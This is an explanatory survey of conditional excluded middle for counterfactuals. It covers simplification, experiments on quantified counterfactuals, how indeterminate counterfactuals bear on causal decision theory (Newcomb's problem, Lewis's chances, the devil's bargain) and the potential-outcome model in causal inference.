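CEM also conflicts with a principle that doesn't involve "might". From "If Hiro or Ezra had come, we would have solved the puzzle", it is natural to infer that we would have solved it if Hiro had come, and also if Ezra had. Logicians call this inference simplification. Cariani and Goldstein prove that simplification and CEM together have absurd results. For example, we could not reject both "If Abe flies, then Cleo swims" and "If Bea runs, then Cleo does not swim", even if what Abe, Bea and Cleo do is unrelated.

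The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the conflict with an example adapted from a 2025 paper by Willer. An urn holds 90 gold coins, 10 silver coins and one plastic coin, and only gold wins. Simplification implies that "If John were to draw a gold or silver coin, he would win" is false, because silver loses, and that the same sentence with "lose" is false, because gold wins. CEM implies that one of them is true. Credences seem to favour CEM here too, because it is natural to think it 90% likely that John would win.

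Simplification also has problems. It may well be true that if Spain had joined the Allies or the Axis in the Second World War, it would have joined the Axis. But it does not follow that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis. A supporter of CEM can therefore reject simplification as a general rule. Cariani and Goldstein keep both principles but give up the transitivity of entailment, so A can entail B, and B can entail C, without A entailing C.

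### "Should", "think" and "want"

Todd and colleagues accept that the sentences about students sound equivalent, but doubt that CEM is the reason. Other words show the same pattern:

- "No one who is here should leave" sounds equivalent to "Everyone who is here should stay."
- "No student thinks they passed" sounds equivalent to "Every student thinks they failed."
- "No student wants to leave" sounds equivalent to "Every student wants to stay."

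If this pattern established an excluded middle for "would", it would establish one for the other words too. Everyone would have an opinion on everything. A two-year-old, for example, would have an opinion on whether Homer was a real person. Nobody would be indifferent about anything, and every act would be either required or forbidden.

We can also cancel the suggestion that there is no middle case. Todd and colleagues imagine someone who is free to eat anything, and telling them it isn't true that they should eat pizza and isn't true that they shouldn't. This is a little stilted but makes sense. They find that the suggestion can be cancelled for counterfactuals too, since philosophers often deny both that an unflipped coin would have landed heads and that it would have landed tails.

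Stress also matters. "I don't think that you should eat PIZZA" suggests that you should eat something else, but "I don't think that you SHOULD eat pizza" leaves eating pizza optional. Similarly, "None of the coins WOULD have landed heads" sounds less like "All the coins WOULD have landed tails" than it does when "heads" and "tails" are stressed. Todd and colleagues allow that the stress might change "would" into "determinately would", in which case a supporter of CEM could accept the evidence.

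They suggest that the explanation is the question we take a speaker to be answering. "Bob doesn't think that Sam is smart" normally answers the question of what Bob thinks about Sam's intelligence. That question assumes that Bob has an opinion, so we infer that it is unfavourable. Similarly, when we ask how a coin would have landed, we assume that it would have landed one way or the other, so we take "It's not the case that it would have landed heads" to mean that it would have landed tails.

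This reply considerably weakens the arguments from negation and from "no" and "every". It does less against the argument from credences, which Todd and colleagues leave for later work. If we know that a child has never heard of Homer, we give "She thinks that Homer was real" a credence of 0, whereas we seem to give a credence of one half to "If the coin had been flipped, it would have landed heads."

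### Experiments with lotteries and cards

Marty, Romoli and Santorio (2020) tested some of these judgements in *Counterfactuals and Undefinedness*, comparing three theories. The first two were Lewis's every-world rule and Stalnaker's selection function with supervaluation. The third was homogeneity, on which a counterfactual is true if C holds in all the closest A-worlds, false if it holds in none, and undefined if it holds in only some.

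Participants read about lotteries in which only some of the tickets sold won a prize. They gave middling ratings to "If ticket #37 was bought, it would win." But they rated "None of the tickets would win, if it was bought" as low as sentences that were clearly false. Lewis's rule makes the "none" sentence true, because no ticket wins in all the closest worlds where someone buys it.

Supporters of homogeneity could still explain these results. They often add that people treat an undefined sentence as true or false depending on what matters in the context, so participants may have rejected the "none" sentence because they cared about whether each ticket had a chance. Ramotowska, Marty and colleagues therefore varied what mattered in *Counterfactuals (not) under discussion*. Some participants read about an investor who wanted at least a chance of winning, and others about one who wanted to win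 every time. Participants decided whether their investor would enter the lottery, then used a slider to rate sentences such as "Some of these tickets would have won if they had been bought."

The investor's aim made a large difference to the decision but had no significant effect on the ratings of the counterfactuals. In the mixed lottery, 90% of answers were in favour of entering when the investor wanted a chance of winning, compared with 17% when the investor wanted to win every time. In a final sample of 87 people, sentences with "every" or "none" scored about 77 points lower than those with "some" or "not every", on a roughly 100-point scale.

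*Counterfactuals and quantificational force* (Ramotowska, Marty and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that again favour selection. According to online notes on the paper, one used a card game and had 94 participants in its final sample. The table gives each theory's predictions for mixed cases and the mean ratings from the card game, on a scale from 0 (completely false) to 99 (completely true). Each pair of ratings gives the group concerned with having a chance first, then the group concerned with a guaranteed win.

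| | Every | Some | None | Not every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's rule | false | false | true | true |
| Homogeneity, if a chance matters | true | true | false | false |
| Homogeneity, if a guarantee matters | false | false | true | true |
| Selection with supervaluation | false | true | false | true |
| Mean ratings | 1.2, 1.5 | 97.2, 96.1 | 0.9, 3.3 | 86.1, 82.1 |

Only selection matches the whole pattern. According to the notes, the group's concern affected ratings of plain sentences like "The players won this round", which averaged 42.2 in one group and 29.6 in the other. So what mattered to people could affect the ratings, but it did not affect those of the counterfactuals.

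However, the match holds only if Stalnaker's theory has a further rule to exclude certain choices. "None of these tickets would have won" is false under supervaluation only if every permitted choice makes at least one ticket a winner. But each ticket has its own antecedent, so without that rule the logic allows a choice that picks a losing world for every ticket.

Todd and colleagues also warn that ordinary people may assume that some unmentioned fact settles what would have happened. Participants could easily assume this about a lottery, because the draw may pick a winning number whether or not anyone has bought that ticket. If it does, certain unsold tickets would have won if someone had bought them, and Lewis's rule also makes the "some" sentence true and the "none" sentence false. The participants' answers can separate the theories only if participants understand that nothing settles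 the outcome, as with the coin that nobody flips.

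## How should a decision-maker treat a counterfactual with no determinate answer?

People choosing between acts usually ask what would happen if they did each one. If that question sometimes has no determinate answer, they need another way to compare the acts. This problem most directly affects the version of causal decision theory that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, which calculates an act's value from credences in counterfactuals. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, traces the approach to a 1972 suggestion by Stalnaker.

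### Gibbard and Harper's rule

To find the value of an act A, Gibbard and Harper take each possible outcome O, multiply the agent's credence in A > O by how much O is worth to the agent, and add up the results:

U(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(A > O) × V(O)

The older rule, evidential decision theory, uses the probability of O given A instead of the credence in A > O. The two rules disagree about Newcomb's problem. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

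You expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 given that you take only the closed box, and only $11,000 given that you take both. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box. But your choice cannot change what is already in it. If your credence that the million is there is q, Gibbard and Harper value taking only the closed box at $1,000,000 × q and taking both at $1,000 more, whatever q is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this kind of difference as one between auspicious acts, which are good news, and efficacious acts, which bring about good results.

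This calculation depends on how we read the counterfactuals. Dorst argues that if the predictor is right in all nearby worlds, the closest worlds where you take one box are worlds where it predicted that you would, so Gibbard and Harper's rule also favours taking one box. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, agrees that many people can hear "If you had taken one box, you would have got the million" as true. But causal decision theorists need a different reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and what it influences. As with Caesar's weapons, stating the purpose settles which reading is right, but ties can remain even then.

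### A flip worth nothing

Suppose you can either have 40 for certain or flip a fair coin that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails. Nothing determines in advance how the coin would land. If you give a credence of one half each to "If I flipped, it would land heads" and "If I flipped, it would land tails", the flip is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so you should flip.

On Lewis's every-world rule, however, both counterfactuals are false if you do not flip. If you are certain of this, your credence in each is 0, so the flip is worth 0 × 100 + 0 × 0 = 0. You should then prefer the 40, or even a penny, to the flip. Gallow gives a worse example, in which someone charges you $100 for a bet that pays $1 on heads. You would lose either $99 or $100, but if you are certain that both counterfactuals are false, the bet is worth 0, the same as declining it, so you are permitted to accept.

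The problem arises because the credences add up to less than 1, which makes the weighted average depend on where we put the zero on the scale of value. For example, we can subtract 50 from every payoff in the first choice, so that heads is worth 50, tails −50 and the sure option −10. The differences between the payoffs stay the same. But with weights of 0, the flip is still worth 0, so it now beats the sure option. With weights of one half, the flip is better by 10 on both scales.

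If exactly one outcome must follow an act, conditional excluded middle (CEM) implies that exactly one of the counterfactuals linking the act to an outcome is true. A coherent agent's credences in those counterfactuals therefore add up to 1. Fusco suggests in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that this is why Gibbard and Harper needed CEM, although they had reservations about it.

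Supervaluation preserves CEM but may not be enough to support the rule. It makes neither "would land heads" nor "would land tails" true, so it does not explain why your credence in each should be one half. Gallow concludes that the rule needs a stronger assumption, *counterfactual determinacy*, which says that for each act A there is some outcome O for which A > O is true. Supporters of supervaluation could instead set credence in a sentence to the share of permitted choices that make it true, but they would need to weight those choices, and for a coin the obvious weights are the chances.

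### Lewis's use of chances

Lewis brings in chances directly in "Causal Decision Theory" (1981). He starts from *dependency hypotheses*, each of which specifies as fully as possible how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. His example is a cat called Bruce, whom he can brush, stroke or leave alone, and who may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. On one hypothesis, the purring depends on what Lewis does. On another, Bruce stays silent whatever Lewis does. With three acts and three possible results for each, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses of this kind. The value of an act is its value under each hypothesis, weighted by the agent's credence in that hypothesis:

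U(A) = the sum, over all dependency hypotheses K, of P(K) × V(A and K)

If there is always a fact about which outcome would follow each act, we can write each hypothesis as a list of counterfactuals, one for each act. Lewis shows that this gives Gibbard and Harper's theory. But no such list is true of the coin if "would land heads" and "would land tails" are both false. Lewis therefore changes the consequents to specify the chances of outcomes instead of the outcomes.

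"If I flipped, the chance of heads would be one half" can be true even when it is indeterminate how the coin would land. The coin lands heads in some of the closest worlds where you flip it and tails in others, but in all of them the chance of heads was one half. If heads is worth 100 and tails 0, the flip is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. If you think it equally likely that the coin is fair and that it has two heads, the flip is worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75.

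A decision-maker can reject conditional excluded middle (CEM) for an unflipped coin and still value the flip correctly. Valuing the flip requires weights that add up to 1, but this does not show that there is a fact about how the coin would have landed.

Lewis does need a limited form of CEM, however. For each act, there must be a particular set of chances that the outcomes would have. Gallow reports that Lewis accepted this "not without misgivings", probably because he worried that the chances themselves might sometimes be unsettled. James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, thinks they sometimes are. He asks what the chance is that, if you had one more child than you ever actually have, she would grow up to be a dentist. He thinks this question has no answer, because the actual facts do not make any particular chance reasonable.

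### Options that leave something open

A simpler example shows how this indeterminacy affects a decision. You can have 40 for certain, or ask a friend to take one of two boxes for you. You know that the left box holds 100 and the right box holds nothing, but your friend doesn't. Suppose there is no fact about which box your friend would take, and no definite chance of either.

As in the Bizet and Verdi example, nothing breaks the tie. Asking your friend is worth 100 if we resolve it in favour of the left box and 0 if we resolve it in favour of the right box. One value is above 40 and the other below, so it is unsettled which option is better.

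Joyce's theory, which replaces credences in counterfactuals with weights that always add up to 1, gives a similar result. Gallow explains that Joyce requires an outcome's weight to be at least the chance you expect it would have, and at most 1 minus the chance you expect its opposite would have. When the act would not give the outcome any definite chance, the weight can be anything from 0 to 1, so asking your friend could have any value from 0 to 100.

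Splitting the weight evenly would value the option at 50, but there are no equal chances here to justify that split, as there are with the coin. It is also not always clear what "evenly" means. Suppose there were a third box, also empty. The option would be worth about 33 if the weight were split evenly among the boxes, but 50 if it were split evenly between getting the full box and getting an empty one. Since 40 lies between these values, what you should do would depend on which split you chose.

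It is better to make the option more specific if you can. For example, "Ask my friend to take the left box" is worth 100 if your friend would do as you ask. But you don't need to settle every detail. Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, give the example of Rhodri, a prisoner in a tower whose guards were attentive all last week. If he had tried to escape, he might have done so on any day from Monday to Friday. He would have had no chance on any of those days, so we don't need to know which day he would have chosen to conclude that he would have failed. Similarly, if the right box held 60 instead of nothing, asking your friend would be worth more than 40 whichever box your friend would take.

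Indeterminacy in a counterfactual matters to a choice only when different ways of resolving it favour different acts. Even then, the agent can often remove it by choosing a more specific act. Joyce's example is harder because prospective parents cannot make "have another child" specific enough to determine the child's career. If their decision depended on that career, the theory might not determine what they should do, and it would need a further principle for choosing between options whose values are unsettled.

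### A bargain with the devil

Elstein and Williams raise a different objection to using credences in counterfactuals. Lewis and others treat worlds with bizarre events as further from the actual world, to make it true that a glass would have fallen if dropped. Elstein and Williams argue that this leads to terrible decisions.

In their example, the devil offers you a game. If you decline, you get 0. If you play, he flips a fair coin N times. If every flip lands heads, you go to hell, which is worth −100. Otherwise, you get a sweet worth 1. Going by the chances, the game is worth 1 − 101/2^N, which is about −0.58 for six flips and 0.21 for seven, so you should play only if there are at least seven flips. If hell is worse, you should insist on more flips.

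Now suppose there are a billion flips, but hell is bad enough that even this tiny risk is not worth taking. Suppose also that worlds with such an extraordinary run of heads are further away. Then it is true that if you played, the coin would not land heads every time. Someone who knows this and is certain that they will not play gives hell a weight of 0, so Gibbard and Harper's rule values the game at 1, however bad hell is.

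Lewis's rule avoids this result, because the chance of hell would still be above 0 if you played. But Elstein and Williams change the example so that the bizarre event is part of how you accept the offer. For instance, you might accept by waving a flag, and go to hell if the flag passes through a wall. Lewis measures the chances just after the act, when the flag either has or has not passed through the wall. If the closest worlds contain no such event, its chance would be 0 by then, and the risk would again have no effect on the decision.

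They prefer to weight each outcome by its actual chance given the act, which is the chance of the act and outcome together divided by the chance of the act. This gives 50 for the coin flip without using counterfactuals. They still think counterfactuals are useful for explaining our reasons to ourselves and others. The proposal removes the problem of ties wherever there are definite chances, but it does not help with Joyce's child or with your friend and the boxes.

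### Foreseeing what you will do

So far, the examples have mostly concerned someone who is certain that they won't perform the act. An agent who may yet flip the coin is in a slightly different position, as a result that Gibbard and Harper proved shows. It says that the credence in A > C given A equals the credence in C given A. Fusco sets out the proof:

1. The credence in A > C given A is the credence that A and A > C are both true, divided by the credence in A.
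2. When A is true, A > C is true exactly when C is. So the credence that A and A > C are both true equals the credence that A and C are both true.
3. The result is the credence in A and C together, divided by the credence in A, which is the credence in C given A.

Gibbard and Harper derived step 2 from conditional excluded middle (CEM) and the rule that A and A > C together imply C. Fusco points out that step 2 also holds without CEM if, as Lewis accepts, no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world is to itself.

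Rejecting CEM but keeping Gibbard and Harper's rule has an odd consequence. Suppose your credence that you will flip the coin is p. Your credence in "It would land heads" is one half given that you flip and 0 given that you don't, so overall it is p/2. The flip is then worth 100 × p/2 = 50p, which exceeds 40 only if p is above 0.8, so you should flip only if you are already more than 80% sure that you will. Lewis's chance version and the version with CEM both avoid this, since they value the flip at 50 however likely you are to flip.

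The result also bears on a proposal by Andy Egan. Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator, which she wants to do only if she would hit him. She knows that a certain brain lesion causes people both to shoot and to aim badly, but she thinks she probably doesn't have it. Her credence that she would hit him if she shot might be 0.9. But if she learned that she had shot, she would suspect that she had the lesion, and her credence might fall to 0.2. Egan thinks she should anticipate this change and not shoot.

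On this proposal, agents should use the credences in counterfactuals that they would have after learning which act they performed. By the proof, these credences equal the probabilities of the outcomes given the act, which evidential decision theory uses. The proposal therefore also implies that agents should take one box in Newcomb's problem, although Egan agrees with causal decision theorists that they should take both.

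Fusco proves a similar result for Lewis's version, so appealing to chances does not restore the difference. A causal decision theorist can reply that Egan's argument is only the evidential argument in another form. Fusco prefers to reply that accepting a counterfactual about chance constrains our credences directly, as accepting a "might" sentence does, and that the usual rule for learning new facts does not apply.

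### Regretting what you did not do

Step 2 of the proof also removes the problem of ties for an act once someone has done it. If you flip the coin and it lands tails, you get nothing, and you know you would have had 40 if you had taken the sure option. But if you take the 40 and nobody flips the coin, it is much less clear whether you have anything to regret. It might be true that you would have been 60 better off flipping it, but only if there are hidden facts about how unflipped coins would have landed.

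Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, distinguishes two things we might mean by what a person objectively ought to do: what an omniscient and rational being with appropriate interests would want the person to do, and what the person has most reason to do. Hare argues that these can differ.

This could happen with the coin, for example. Suppose you are going to flip it and it will land tails. An omniscient being who wished you well would know this and want you to take the 40 instead. If you are not going to flip, there is no result to know, so the being could go only by the chances, which favour flipping. What it wants would therefore depend on what you are going to do. But if your reasons come from the chances, you have most reason to flip in both cases.

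One kind of regret still makes sense even if there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. If you took the 40, you can regret passing up an option worth 50, but it would not be true to say that you would have won.

### Sorting patients by what they would have done

Counterfactuals also guide decisions indirectly, through research on which treatments work. In health and social science, much of this research uses the potential-outcome model, also called the Rubin causal model. *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference* (Lin 2024) points out that the model assumes CEM. Lin describes the model as a game in which nature deals each person a set of cards. One card has "if you took the treatment" on the back and either "cured" or "not cured" on the face. The person turns the card over only if they take the treatment, but the answer is on the face whether or not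 they do.

The assumption matters when researchers can offer a treatment but cannot make anyone take it. They offer it to a randomly chosen group and compare this group with a control group that gets no offer. The model sorts people into four types:

| Type | With the offer | Without the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Compliers | would take it | would not take it |
| Defiers | would not take it | would take it |
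| Always-takers | would take it | would take it |
| Never-takers | would not take it | would not take it |

Suppose 70% of the people offered a treatment take it, and 10% of those not offered it get it some other way. If there are no defiers, the 30% who refuse the offer are never-takers and the 10% who take the treatment without an offer are always-takers. Random assignment should give both groups about the same mix of types, so the remaining 60% are compliers.

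Now suppose that 50% of people are cured with the offer and 32% without it. If the offer affects cures only by getting people to take the treatment, the 18-point difference must come from the compliers, because the offer doesn't change whether anyone else takes it. The treatment therefore raises the cure rate among compliers by 0.18/0.6 = 0.3, or 30 percentage points. Researchers call this the local average treatment effect. The method for estimating it contributed to the 2021 Nobel Prize in Economics, and researchers have applied it to the Vietnam draft lottery to study how military service affected earnings.

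CEM guarantees that everyone belongs to one of the four types. Someone who refuses the offer is a never-taker if they would also have gone without the treatment had there been no offer, and a defier if they would have taken it. But if their decision without the offer would have been a matter of chance, like a coin toss, there may be no fact about what they would have done, in which case they are neither. Subtracting the never-takers and always-takers from the population would then leave such people as well as the compliers.

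Lin first uses the model's success to argue for CEM. We should believe our best theory of causal inference, and that theory seems to need CEM. The statistician Philip Dawid challenged the assumption in 2000, but it has remained part of the theory. Lin then undermines this argument by proving that the main result also holds in a new theory without CEM. This theory combines the potential-outcome model with causal Bayes nets, which represent how the probability of each variable depends on its direct causes. Researchers can therefore keep their method for estimating treatment effects without assuming there is always a fact about what each patient would have done.
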